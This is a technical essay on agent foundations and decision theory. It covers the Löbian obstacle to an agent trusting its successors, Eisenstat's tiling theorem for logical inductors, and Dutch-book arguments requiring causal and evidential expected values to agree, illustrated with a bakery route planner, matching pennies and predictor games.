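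Other chains never run out. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) explains that Gödel's theorem rules out a circle of systems that each prove the next one consistent, but not every infinite descent. Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay showed that a computer can generate an endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves the next consistent. What each system proves about the next can't be much stronger than consistency. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that no such sequence exists if every system must be *2-consistent* and prove that the next one is too. A 2-consistent system does not contradict any true statement of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that …", where a computer can check the condition after "such that".

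### Remedies and what they give up

Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses an endless chain to build agents that can approve successors indefinitely. Each system T*ₙ* consists of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and one further axiom:

If *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then T*ₙ₊₁* is consistent.

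For any particular *n*, T*ₙ* can check by calculation that *n* encodes no such proof, so it proves that T*ₙ₊₁* is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove that this works for every *n* at once, which is how the construction avoids Löb's theorem. The systems' proof-theoretic ordinals, a common measure of strength, stop decreasing after a finite number of steps.

Knowing that the successor's system is consistent is enough for some goals. Suppose the system proves that an action achieves the goal "the world is never destroyed". If this were false, the world would be destroyed at some definite time. In a computable world, a finite calculation would show this, and the system could prove the calculation's result, contradicting its earlier proof. A consistent system therefore can't be wrong when it proves that an action achieves such a goal. But it can be wrong about "the button is pressed at some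 time", because no finite calculation would expose the error if nobody ever pressed the button. An agent that relies only on consistency has to give up goals of this second kind.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the remedy to agents that maximise a discounted sum of rewards, in which the weights of later rewards shrink fast enough to have a finite total. If the claim that an action is at least as good as the fallback is false, a finite calculation can show this. After enough steps, the action's rewards so far, plus the most that could still follow, come to less than the fallback has already earned. This approach requires discounting, and the weights and expected rewards must be computable.

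Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's earlier endless chain of systems places no such limit on goals. Each system proves that everything the next one proves is true. But Fallenstein notes that these systems, although consistent, are unsound. They prove some false statements, so an agent that uses them can prove that an action will succeed when it will actually fail.

Unlimited trust would also create a problem, the *procrastination paradox*. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed later. Both outcomes achieve the goal, so it waits. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. An agent that uses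 ordinary ZFC can't trust its successor in this way, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore also prevents this failure, and a good remedy must remove the obstacle without bringing back the paradox.

Some remedies change the logic. Weaver adds a predicate meaning "there is a perfect rational justification for asserting this", and obtains a system that proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The system has no general rule that whatever is assertible is true, so the agent must accept assertibility as sufficient grounds for acting. The system also can't assume, for statements about assertibility, that either the statement or its negation holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two replacements. This suggests that the obstacle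 also affects agents that don't search for formal proofs.

In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares wrote that proof-based agents are unrealistic but worth studying, because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code and because similar problems seemed likely to appear in other frameworks. In the abstract of their 2015 MIRI report, they also hoped that work on proofs would yield insights for more realistic approaches.

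### Probabilities in place of proofs

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. To see why, replace "T proves φ" with "my probability for φ is at least 99 per cent". The counterpart of Löb's theorem would then be:

If a reasoner can prove "if my probability for φ is at least 99 per cent, then φ", then it can prove φ.

Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, and it knows that it assigns a probability arbitrarily close to 1 to anything it has proved. Suppose it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is below 99 per cent. It can therefore prove the statement "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 99 per cent, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first part is false. But it can't prove 0 = 1 unless it is inconsistent,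 so the counterpart of Löb's theorem fails.

A proof-based agent can't reason in the same way, because it would need to prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules that out.

The standard proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that if a theory T proves φ, then T also proves that it proves φ. Armstrong considered reasoners that know their own probabilities only to within a margin of error, which can be as small as one likes but never zero. Each time such a reasoner moves from "φ is probable" to "it is probable that φ is probable", it must allow for a little more error, but the proof works only if the extra error is exactly zero.

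A probabilistic agent may therefore believe that its successor's confident judgements are usually right without having to approve every possible action. But the failure of Löb's theorem does not show that they are usually right, or that the successor's choices are good. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any agent would keep its own design.

The system that prompted Armstrong's observation, devised by Paul Christiano and others, was also far from being a working agent. Yudkowsky introduced it in March 2013 in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, where he wrote that the obstacle would remain until someone had a computable version and had worked through the case of a self-modifying agent that used it. Fallenstein and Soares later reported that the procrastination paradox affects Christiano's system in almost the same form as it affects proof-based ones.

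Logical inductors, which followed in 2016, are computable. But an agent that uses one still needs a reason to expect that whatever action its successor chooses will be at least as good as any specific action the agent could name and fix in advance.

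## Eisenstat's theorem for logical inductors

Sam Eisenstat proved a theorem that supplies such a reason if the agent meets a version of the equality condition. In the long run, the agent expects no gain from letting a fixed rule, such as "take the ring road every day", replace its own choices for a fixed number of steps. Alex Appel wrote up the proof in 2018.

### The agent and its utility function

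Each day, forever, the agent takes action 0 or action 1. For the bakery's program, these could be the bridge and the ring road. A utility function U maps the infinite list of actions to a number between 0 and 1. U must be computable, though the computation may take far longer than the agent has. It must also be continuous, which here means that for any margin of error, some finite number of early actions determines the utility to within that margin.

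For example, a utility function is continuous if a good delivery on day *n* adds 1/2ⁿ and a bad one adds nothing, because the first ten days determine the utility to within 1/1,024 and later days narrow it further. A function that returns 1 if the agent ever presses a button and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because the utility could still be 0 or 1 after any number of days without a press. The theorem therefore does not cover the goal in the procrastination paradox.

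U's only inputs are the actions. Whether the bridge is open on a given day must follow from the definition of U and the actions so far, so all of the agent's uncertainty is about the results of computations. The agent can easily replace a 0 in the list of actions with a 1 and work out what U would have returned. In the five-and-ten problem, it can calculate that taking the $10 would have earned it more, so it doesn't get stuck taking the $5. In Newcomb's problem, the same method leads it to take both boxes, because changing the action in the calculation does not change the prediction.

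Conditioning would work badly here. A particular run of 20 actions, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about one in a million. To condition on that run, the agent must divide by this number, which magnifies small errors in its other probabilities.

Let *p* be the list of actions up to yesterday, and let *own* stand for all the actions that the agent's algorithm will choose from then on. Then U(*p*, own) is the utility of carrying on as usual, which is the generic claim, and U(*p*, 0, own) is the utility of taking action 0 today and then carrying on. Let Eₜ be the agent's expectation on day *t*. The agent takes action 0 if

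Eₜ(U(*p*, 0, own)) ≥ Eₜ(U(*p*, 1, own)),

and otherwise takes action 1.

Because the utility function is continuous, the expected utilities of all the ways the agent could carry on, good or bad, get closer together over time. In the delivery example, everything the agent does from day 21 onwards can change the utility by less than a millionth. A theorem that the agent's choices are as good as the rule's "in the limit" would therefore be trivial, since it would hold even if the agent chose badly.

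The remedy is to rescale the utility each day. Let δ be an upper bound on how much the remaining actions can still change it. With the terms ordered so that better actions score higher, the rescaled utility of today's action is

1/2 + (U with that action − U with the action the agent takes) / 2δ.

The action the agent takes scores exactly 1/2, and the alternative scores between 0 and 1. If the agent makes a good delivery on day 21, the bad delivery it avoided scores 1/4. The same is true on day 1,000, although the delivery's original value has shrunk almost to nothing by then. From here on, U means the rescaled utility.

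Eisenstat's version also gives every trader in the inductor's market a list of the agent's past actions each day. Without the list, a trader would have to find the statements about the actual history of actions, and after 30 days there are more than a billion possible histories. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm does not "think about what to think about", so nothing directs the market toward statements about the agent's own situation. An efficient trader might not even be able to work out the agent's past actions, because they depend on prices that take a long time to compute.

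### Expectations about later expectations

U(*p*, own) is a *logically uncertain variable*, Garrabrant and colleagues' term for a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. "The output of this program" is another example. The agent can write down the formula without knowing the number.

On day *n*, the inductor calculates the expectation of a variable between 0 and 1 by averaging its probabilities that the variable exceeds each of *n* evenly spaced thresholds. On day 4, for example, the thresholds are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and probabilities of 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 give an expectation of 0.6. The more obvious method is to multiply the value of each interval by the probability that the variable lies in it and add up the results, but this could give a total above 1 if the inductor has not yet learned that a variable cannot lie in two intervals at once.

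Eisenstat's proof uses three theorems about these expectations. Each concerns a sequence of variables, one for each day, that a program can write down in polynomial time, even if it cannot calculate their values that quickly. Below, a ≈ b means that a − b tends to zero as the days pass, and a ≳ b means that a is at least as large as b, apart from an error that tends to zero.

- **Theorem 4.8.4** concerns sums. If the axioms prove every day that Z = *a*X + *b*Y, then E(Z) ≈ *a*E(X) + *b*E(Y). With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this means that the expectations of provably equal variables converge, even if nobody has calculated either variable.
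- **Theorem 4.8.10** concerns inequalities. If a weighted sum of variables is at least *b* in every world consistent with the axioms, its expectation is ≳ *b*.
- **Theorem 4.12.1** concerns the future. Today's expectation of a variable matches today's expectation of a later expectation of it: Eₜ(X) ≈ Eₜ(E*later*(X)).

A trading argument shows why the theorem about the future is plausible. Suppose that, day after day, an inductor values a variable at 40 cents but expects to value it at 60 cents a week later. A trader could buy the variable for 40 cents and sell for 60 cents a promise to pay whatever the variable's price is in a week. A week later, the trader sells the variable at that price and uses the money to keep the promise. The trader makes 20 cents whatever the later price is, and a logical inductor's prices cannot allow this profit forever.

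Theorem 4.12.1 resembles Appel's assumption about a later self's expectations, but it doesn't include the further statement φ. The theorem is enough here because Eisenstat's agent substitutes its actions into U and never conditions on them.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a conditional result, Theorem 4.12.4. Suppose you ask an inductor how likely a statement is if, on some later day, it will give the statement a probability above 95 per cent. Its answer will be at least about 95 per cent, even if it now thinks the statement unlikely. The theorem has to blur the threshold slightly because of statements such as this one:

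On that later day, I will give this statement a probability below 50 per cent.

If the later probability is 50 per cent or more, the statement is false. The present inductor can infer this, so in that case it should not defer to the later probability. Garrabrant and colleagues handle such statements with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 near the threshold, instead of a sharp cut-off.

### What the theorem assumes and concludes

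The rule B can be any program that takes the number of the day and outputs 0 or 1 in polynomial time. Examples are "always take the ring road" and "take the bridge on days whose number is prime". B*ₖ* is the rule's actions on the *k* days starting today, and U(*p*, B*ₖ*, own) is the utility of handing control to the rule for those *k* days and taking it back afterwards.

Choose a fixed number *c*. Under the assumption below, the theorem's conclusion is that, for every such rule and every *k* up to *c* + 1,

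Eₜ(U(*p*, own)) ≳ Eₜ(U(*p*, B*ₖ*, own)).

The assumption is a version of the equality condition. Let *q* be the real list of past actions with any of the last *c* entries changed, and let ⌜*a*⌝ be the name of the action that the agent's algorithm takes after that history. Then the agent must satisfy

Eₜ(U(*q*, own)) ≈ Eₜ(U(*q*, ⌜*a*⌝, own)).

This must hold even in a history where the agent has just spent *c* days acting out of character. There are 2*ᶜ* ways to fill in the last *c* actions, so for *c* = 10 the agent must satisfy 1,024 conditions. The theorem also assumes that the errors in all these conditions shrink at least as fast as some known, efficiently computable bound.

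The proof uses altered histories because it depends on what the agent would think if the rule had already been in effect for a few days. For a single day, the real past is enough.

### The proof for one step

Let ⌜*b*⌝ be the name of the rule's action today.

1. Eₜ(U(*p*, own)) ≈ Eₜ(U(*p*, ⌜*a*⌝, own)), by the equality condition.
2. Eₜ(U(*p*, ⌜*a*⌝, own)) ≥ Eₜ(U(*p*, ⌜*b*⌝, own)), because the agent takes the action with the higher expected utility, and ⌜*b*⌝ was available.
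3. Eₜ(U(*p*, ⌜*b*⌝, own)) ≈ Eₜ(U(*p*, B₁, own)), by Theorem 4.8.4. The rule is quick to compute, so a program can write down both variables in time, and the axioms prove that they are equal.

Together, these lines show that the agent expects its own choice to be at least as good as the rule's, up to an error that tends to zero.

The proof switches between generic and specific claims twice. In line 3, the agent can justify the switch by running the rule and seeing that it outputs the ring road. In line 1, the agent can't calculate its choice this way, because that choice depends on the expectations it is forming, so the proof uses the assumption to justify the switch.

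### From one step to several

This reasoning also applies to a longer handover. Suppose the bakery's program already expects no gain from letting the ring-road rule run for two days. After those two days, the program would take back control on the third morning, compare the bridge with the ring road, and take whichever looked better. That morning, it would expect its choice to be at least as good as a third day under the rule. Today the program trusts the expectations it would have that morning, so it expects no gain from a third day either.

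Formally, suppose that the agent has the result for *k* days:

Eₜ(U(*p*, own)) ≳ Eₜ(U(*p*, B*ₖ*, own)).

The proof for *k* + 1 days starts from the right-hand side.

1. *Move to the later expectation.* By Theorem 4.12.1, Eₜ(U(*p*, B*ₖ*, own)) ≈ Eₜ(Eₜ₊*ₖ*(U(*p*, B*ₖ*, own))). The inner expectation belongs to the agent on the day it would take back control.
2. *Name the rule's past actions.* Inside the later expectation, the proof replaces B*ₖ* with the actions themselves, such as 0, 1, 1. Theorem 4.8.4 makes the two later expectations converge, and Theorem 4.8.10 carries the agreement over to today's expectation of them.
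3. *Name the agent's next action.* The equality condition, applied to the history in which the rule has been in charge, lets the proof replace "whichever action I choose" with ⌜*a*⌝.
4. *Apply the choice rule.* On day *t* + *k*, the agent gives ⌜*a*⌝ at least as high an expected utility as the rule's next action. By Theorem 4.8.10, today's agent expects this too.
5. *Return to the present.* The proof puts the generic description of the rule's actions back, by the same reasoning as in step 2, and uses Theorem 4.12.1 again to remove the later expectation. The result is Eₜ(U(*p*, B*ₖ*₊₁, own)).

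Each line is at least as large as the next, apart from an error that tends to zero, so the result holds for *k* + 1 days. The argument can be repeated until the imagined history contains more than *c* altered actions. The equality condition then no longer applies, and step 3 fails.

The known bound on the errors lets the agent carry an approximation between two later expectations back to the present. Today's agent needs to know how close the expectations will be on a particular later day, not just that they will eventually agree. For provably equal variables, Appel argues that the market supplies a bound. If the gap between their prices were 1/*t* on day *t*, a trader could buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one every day, and the total profit, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, would grow without limit. Appel had not checked this argument rigorously. In step 3 the equality is only assumed,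 and Appel saw no clear way for a trader to exploit a gap, so the theorem assumes a bound there.

### When the agent could meet the assumption

abramdemski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, describes three ways in which an agent could satisfy the basic equality, leaving aside the altered histories.

In one case, the agent learns to predict its own action, so its expectation of "whichever action I choose" already takes the choice into account. Requiring every agent to do this would conflict with the Vingean principle, and some situations make it impossible. For example, if someone offers you $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly you expected the action you take, you have a reason to take an action you didn't expect.

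In another, plugging in an action gives the same value as conditioning on it, for every action the agent might take. If one action were clearly better than the other, the agent could predict that it would take that action. So it can remain unsure only between actions of about equal value, as in the two-door case.

The equality could also hold by coincidence. Suppose an agent considers itself equally likely to take either of two actions, and plugging in either gives 0.5. Conditioning might give 0.8 for one action and 0.2 for the other, which also average 0.5. abramdemski has no strong argument against such cases but finds them odd.

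Appel expects the equality to hold in most reasonable environments when the past is real. If the best action and the generic claim had different prices, a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the more expensive one, and profit when the agent took the action. An environment that predicts the agent's choice and punishes it is an exception. Even in a reasonable environment, this argument relies on the agent actually taking the action, so it doesn't support the equality in the altered histories. The theorem requires the logical inductor to be competent in those histories, which it has never experienced, but an inductor that never experiments can stay badly wrong about the results of actions it never takes, even though it is accurate about its usual ones.

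Appel also thinks an agent should be able to reason about its future without turning "I take an action" into "I take this specific action". Today's agent can do this, because the naming in step 3 happens inside the later agent's expectations, and today's agent need not know which action the later agent will name. That is some progress on the Vingean principle. But the proof still depends on the later agent valuing its choice exactly as it values the best named action, and the proof compares the two algorithms' named actions on every day of the handover. Appel doubts that a proof of this form could be general enough. An agent might have good reason to trust its future choices as a whole without being able to make such a comparison for each day.

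### Nine obstacles to a more general theorem

By changing parts of the proof and seeing which steps failed, Appel arrived at a list of nine obstacles:

1. Plugging actions into a utility function brings in the mistakes of causal decision theory.
2. Conditioning on long runs of actions gives unstable values.
3. The agent needs a way to refer to its own situation that still works after it rewrites itself.
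4. A later agent that has forgotten something may favour different actions.
5. A proof that has to name another algorithm's actions covers only algorithms that the agent can compute in advance.
6. Some environments punish whatever a certain kind of agent predictably does.
7. An agent gets no feedback on actions it doesn't take, and a rewrite of its code is often such an action.
8. A proof that has to name the agent's own future actions is probably too narrow.
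9. Trust over a long period requires too many steps, each with its own small doubt.

Appel's follow-up, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, answers or avoids several of these, but does not solve the problems of forgetting and accumulating doubt.

The need to name the rule's actions severely limits which successors the theorem covers. A rule that depends only on the date is blind to the orders, the traffic and the weather, so the agent can name its actions by running it. If the rule depended on its surroundings, the agent would have to simulate those too, which could take far too much computing time. If it depended on the inductor's own future prices, the agent could not name its actions at all, because those prices are not yet available. The bakery's program therefore learns to trust itself over any timetable, but the theorem does not show that it should trust itself over another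 competent route planner, which is the kind of successor for which the Vingean principle matters most.

### When the later agent forgets

The agent in the theorem remembers all its past actions. An agent with less memory could keep only the most recent ones and describe the rest as "whatever my algorithm chose". The traders would also no longer need the full list, but the theorem would extend only about as far as the agent's memory, however large *c* is.

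Suppose the bakery's program keeps a log of the last seven days and is considering ten days under the ring-road rule. On day 11, its log would cover days 4 to 10. It would fill in days 1 to 3 with its own usual choices, even though the rule had made the choices on those days. The program would therefore be estimating the value of a different history on day 11 from the one it is evaluating on day 1.

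Theorem 4.12.1 relates today's expectation of a variable to a later expectation of the *same* variable, so it doesn't help here. An agent can rely on its later opinion when the later agent knows at least as much as it does now, but it loses this guarantee when it can predict that the later agent will have thrown away relevant information.

Rewriting the agent's code can cause a similar confusion. If "whatever my algorithm chose" refers to the old code, then after a rewrite the agent calculates the utility of what the old code would have done. Appel solves this by defining the *n*th action as the one chosen by the *n*th agent in the chain of rewrites. This description stays correct whichever code is running.

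### The swimmer and the receding island

The number of steps in the theorem is fixed in advance, so even on day one million, the theorem gives the agent no reason to trust itself for a million days ahead.

If the horizon grew with time, so that on day *t* the agent trusted itself for another *t* days, the number of equalities it must satisfy would grow too. This would be true even if the proof needed only the histories that an efficient rule could produce. Each equality might hold in the limit without enough of them ever holding on the same day. For example, if one new equality were added each day and the *n*th took 2ⁿ days to become accurate, only the first nine would be accurate by day 1,000, and only the first 19 by day one million.

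The errors also add up, because every extra day in the induction brings several more approximations. If one day's approximations add a total error of 0.001 to the rescaled utility, a ten-day handover has an error of only 0.01. A thousand-day handover could have an error of 1, the whole width of the scale, and the comparison with the rule would then be worthless.

Appel illustrates the problem with a swimmer who wants to reach a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer is confident that anyone who just kept swimming would get there. But at each stroke, the swimmer slightly suspects that they might, for some unknown reason, decide to drown instead of going on. Over enough strokes these doubts become serious, so the swimmer stays on the beach, even though reaching the island would be better. The swimmer could name the simple rule "just keep swimming" in advance and trusts that following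 it leads to the island, but does not trust their own later choices to match it.

An agent that trusts a fixed rule for the whole period, but trusts itself only for the next few steps, may have reason to bind itself to the rule instead of leaving decisions to its later self. The theorem rules this out over short periods but not over long ones.

### Envying another agent's actions and wanting to become it

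The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than trust, as abramdemski points out. An agent that expects no gain from taking another algorithm's actions might still want to become that algorithm, because an agent's rewards can depend on what it *would* have done in situations that never arise.

*Counterfactual mugging* is an example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that compares actions keeps its money and has no reason to become one that pays. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, compared with $0 for one that would refuse. An agent that expects the toss therefore has a reason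 to rewrite itself into one that will pay.

According to abramdemski, counterfactual mugging violates none of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem compares sequences of actions, but the agent earns the $100 after tails because of what its code would output after heads, which is not an action in the sequence. The framework also cannot distinguish actions that change the agent's code from other actions. An agent could satisfy the theorem and still modify itself at the first opportunity.

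An agent that already acted as it would have wanted to commit itself to act beforehand would not need this rewrite. Building such an agent on a logical inductor has proved difficult. Demski and colleagues report that work with Martín Soto in 2023 produced a version, but not a very good one, and did not yield a tiling theorem.

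## When the environment reacts to the choice itself

Eisenstat's theorem assumes the equality condition, but an agent can fail to meet it in a simple game like matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent gets 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. Its opponent predicts the agent's move perfectly and always plays the same move as the agent, so the agent always gets 0.

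An agent that conditions on its actions values this game correctly. Given that it plays heads, the opponent has played heads too, so heads is worth 0. Tails is worth 0 for the same reason. The generic claim "I take an action" is worth the average of the two, which is also 0.

An agent that plugs in its actions holds the prediction fixed. Heads would win if the opponent had predicted tails, and the opponent predicts tails exactly when the agent is going to play tails. The plugged-in value of heads is therefore the agent's probability of playing tails, and the value of tails is its probability of playing heads. If the agent gives itself a 60 per cent chance of playing heads, then heads is worth 0.4 and tails 0.6, so it plays tails. abramdemski describes the agent as always choosing the move it least expects itself to choose. Over many rounds its probabilities settle near 1/2, and so do the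 values of both moves. But the agent has also learned that it lost every round, so it expects 0 from the generic claim.

| Claim | Value by conditioning | Value by plugging in |
|---|---|---|
| "I play heads" | 0 | 1/2 |
| "I play tails" | 0 | 1/2 |
| "I take an action" | 0 | 0 |

Here the generic claim is worth less than either plugged-in value. In the case of the coin and two buttons it was worth more than either, so the failure of the equality condition was harmless.

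### The option of not playing

So far the error costs nothing, because both agents get 0 whatever they do. abramdemski adds a third option, not playing, which is worth 1/4. The agent that conditions compares 1/4 with 0 and stays out. The agent that plugs in compares 1/4 with 1/2, so it plays and gets 0. After a thousand rounds the first agent has 250 and the second has nothing. (One sentence in the post has the "EDT agent" chasing the illusory 1/2. This is a slip for "CDT agent", since the evidential agent expects 0.)

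The causal agent can't avoid the problem by coming to expect that it will stay out. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin when it predicts that the agent won't play. Whatever the opponent plays, exactly one of heads and tails would beat it, so the plugged-in values of the two moves always add up to 1. At least one move is therefore worth 1/2 or more, and always looks better than not playing.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells have used safe options like this one to object to causal decision theory. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) replies that the theory recommends the risky option only to an agent that is neutral about risk. A risk-averse agent could prefer a certain 1/4 to what it takes to be an even chance of 1. But such an agent is still wrong about the odds. If the safe option were worth 0.01 instead of 1/4, all but the most risk-averse agents would choose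 the risky option and get 0.

### Whether the fault lies in the game or in the agent

Sam Eisenstat tends to call environments like this one unfair. The payoff of each action depends on which action the agent actually takes, in a way that makes doing well impossible, so a theorem about sensible agents can reasonably exclude such cases.

abramdemski blames the agent's *counterfactuals*, its beliefs about what would follow from each action. If the other player can see your move, you will get 0 however you move, and a value of 1/2 is a mistake. For an agent that fully understands its situation, the standard is clear: when it plugs in the action it really takes, it should get that action's real consequences. An agent that is still learning can't be expected to manage this from the start. The proposed standard for it is that there should be no systematic way to correct its counterfactuals, much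 as no efficient trader can profit forever from a logical inductor's prices. In matching pennies the correction is obvious, because every round the agent expects 1/2 from its move and gets 0.

A commenter on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* observes that an ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, would do well against such a predictor. It would come to believe that its move causes the opponent's reply. This belief may be physically false, but it leads the learner to assign the right values to its actions.

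*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) gives a related diagnosis using the Sleeping Beauty problem, which concerns what a person should believe about a coin toss if she is woken once or twice depending on the result and can't remember earlier wakings. The paper combines betting arguments about this problem into a case against causal decision theory. According to the paper, the theory fails because it lets outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible affect the decision. Beating the opponent in matching pennies is such an outcome, and it accounts for all of the 1/2.

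The right diagnosis depends on what the opponent tracks. If it matches whatever move anyone makes, no algorithm can win, and the plugged-in values describe wins that no agent could have had. The environment might instead contain a fixed copy of the agent's original code and match that copy's output. A different program could then win by playing the opposite move, so the plugged-in values correctly describe what another program would earn, and the agent loses because of the code it runs. Appel's later argument for keeping one's own algorithm rules out this second case with a fairness assumption.

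### Why agreement between the two values is enough

The 2018 post argues that causal decision theory is rational only if its expectations equal the evidential ones, partly because the equality condition recurs in proofs about self-modification and agreement between the two kinds of expectations would guarantee it.

Suppose that for every action the agent might take, the plugged-in value equals the conditional value. Then

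E(u) = Σ P(*a*) × E(u | α = *a*) = Σ P(*a*) × E(u(*a*)).

The argument first uses the averaging rule and then the agreement between conditional and plugged-in values to show that the generic claim is worth the average of the values by which the agent chooses. Since the agent can remain unsure only between actions of about equal value, that average is about equal to the highest value. The second step fails in matching pennies, where the conditional values average 0 and the plugged-in values average 1/2.

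abramdemski calls agreement sufficient and not necessary because an agent can also meet the condition by predicting its own action, or because the differences between the two kinds of value happen to cancel out. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a causal agent that is certain it will take both boxes expects $1,000 from "I take whichever action I choose" and $1,000 from "I take both boxes". It meets the condition, although it values taking one box at nothing while an evidential agent values it at $1,000,000. In matching pennies the differences can't cancel, because both plugged-in values are too high.

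Of these, only agreement looks like something to design for. Some situations make an agent's action impossible to predict, and nobody has a method for making errors cancel. But a designer could require an agent's plugged-in values to match its conditional ones.

### Selling the agent a bet and buying it back

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one at a time although together they guarantee a loss. In the 2018 post, abramdemski suspected that a Dutch book could be made against an agent with correctable counterfactuals, and *Dutch-Booking CDT* constructs one. It uses Death in Damascus, which has the same structure as matching pennies. An agent can stay in the city or run, and Death has predicted its choice and is waiting wherever the agent will be. Plugging in gives either choice an even chance of survival.

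Along with its choice, the agent may make a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if it survives. It chooses the bet and the action together, so it values the bet by plugging in, which gives 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and it accepts. After it acts, but before it learns anything more, a bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The action is now an ordinary fact, and given that fact the agent expects to die, so it accepts again. The two payments of 3 cancel, and the agent loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. It could foresee this loss, but the second offer will arrive whether or not it takes the first, so by its own calculation the second offer gives it no reason to turn down the first.

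A revised version from October 2020 covers any action that has a positive probability and two different values. It puts the first bet before the decision and the buy-back inside it. For matching pennies, it could go like this:

1. Just before the choice, a bookmaker offers the agent a certificate for 0.2. If the agent plays tails, the certificate is void. If it plays heads, the certificate pays 1/2 minus whatever the agent wins in the game.
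2. The agent isn't choosing a move yet, so it uses its ordinary beliefs. It has a 1/2 chance of playing heads, and given heads it will win 0. The certificate is worth 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the agent buys it.
3. During the choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for 0.1. The agent can now play heads or tails, and with either it can sell or keep the certificate.
4. Plugging in heads, the agent expects to win 1/2, so it expects the certificate to pay nothing and would rather sell. Plugging in tails makes the certificate void, so again it would rather sell.

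The agent sells either way and loses 0.1. The bookmaker needs no inside information, because the scheme uses only the action's probability and its two values, all of which the agent knows. The agent will pay at most the action's probability times the gap between the action's two values for such a certificate. A disagreement about a rare action therefore costs little, or nothing if the action has zero probability.

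When the agent evaluates heads, it only supposes that it plays heads, so the purchase can't be defended by saying that the agent learned something between the two deals. Even if it did observe something between them, it should not have bought, because it would sell at a loss whatever it observed.

A stronger objection concerns where the agent's uncertainty comes from. Suppose an agent always intends to play tails, but a random device makes it play heads once in a thousand rounds so that it can learn what happens. The agent sells the certificate as part of playing tails, and the certificate is void when it plays tails anyway. When the device takes over, the agent isn't choosing, so it need not sell, and the loss is no longer guaranteed. A defender of the argument can answer that causal decision theory still gives bad advice about those rounds, but that doesn't show that the agent is sure to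 lose.

The argument also assumes that the bets don't affect which move the agent chooses. Dutch book arguments usually make a similar assumption, which is more plausible when the stakes are small, but even a small bet can change the agent's choice when two options are nearly tied.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that conditioning and plugging in should give the same value wherever the action has a positive probability. It doesn't favour conditioning, since a causal agent could make the values agree by changing what it holds fixed, so that it treats the opponent's reply in matching pennies as an effect of its own move.

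### Paying to avoid one's own decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, get a similar result with a predictor that is often wrong. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. Whichever box the buyer takes contains money only 25 per cent of the time, so the buyer loses $0.25 per purchase on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25).

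A buyer who plugs in the purchase treats the boxes' contents as fixed. At least one box must contain money, so the buyer's probabilities that each box contains money add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Buying that box seems to yield an expected profit of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer buys it.

The seller can profit even if she predicts correctly only 55 per cent of the time, by putting in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer would then expect to gain at least 5 cents from a purchase but would lose 5.5 cents on average. People are often predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

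Adding an earlier decision makes the case about whether the buyer trusts its later choice. Suppose the seller predicts on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. On Monday the buyer treats Tuesday's purchase as a fact about the world, like any other future event, and expects it to lose $0.25. So the buyer pays the $0.20, although refusing on both days would have cost nothing. On Monday it values the generic claim "I take whichever option I choose on Tuesday" at −$0.25, while on Tuesday the best specific claim seems to be worth at least $0.50. The buyer pays even if it conditions on Monday, as long as it expects to plug in on Tuesday. A buyer that could rewrite itself could instead install code that declines both boxes, which would cost less than the fee.

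*More troublesome sequential choices*, by Schwarz, offers one of several defences of causal decision theory. It holds that an action should maximise expected utility by the beliefs the agent has when it chooses, not those it had before deliberating. As the buyer leans towards one box, it comes to expect the money in the other, so it can't settle on either and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can, the problem has no stable solution, and Schwarz allows that the norms of rationality may not cover this case. The equality condition holds in the first case, where an evenly undecided buyer expects as much from its eventual choice as from either box. It fails in the second, where the buyer expects less from its eventual choice.

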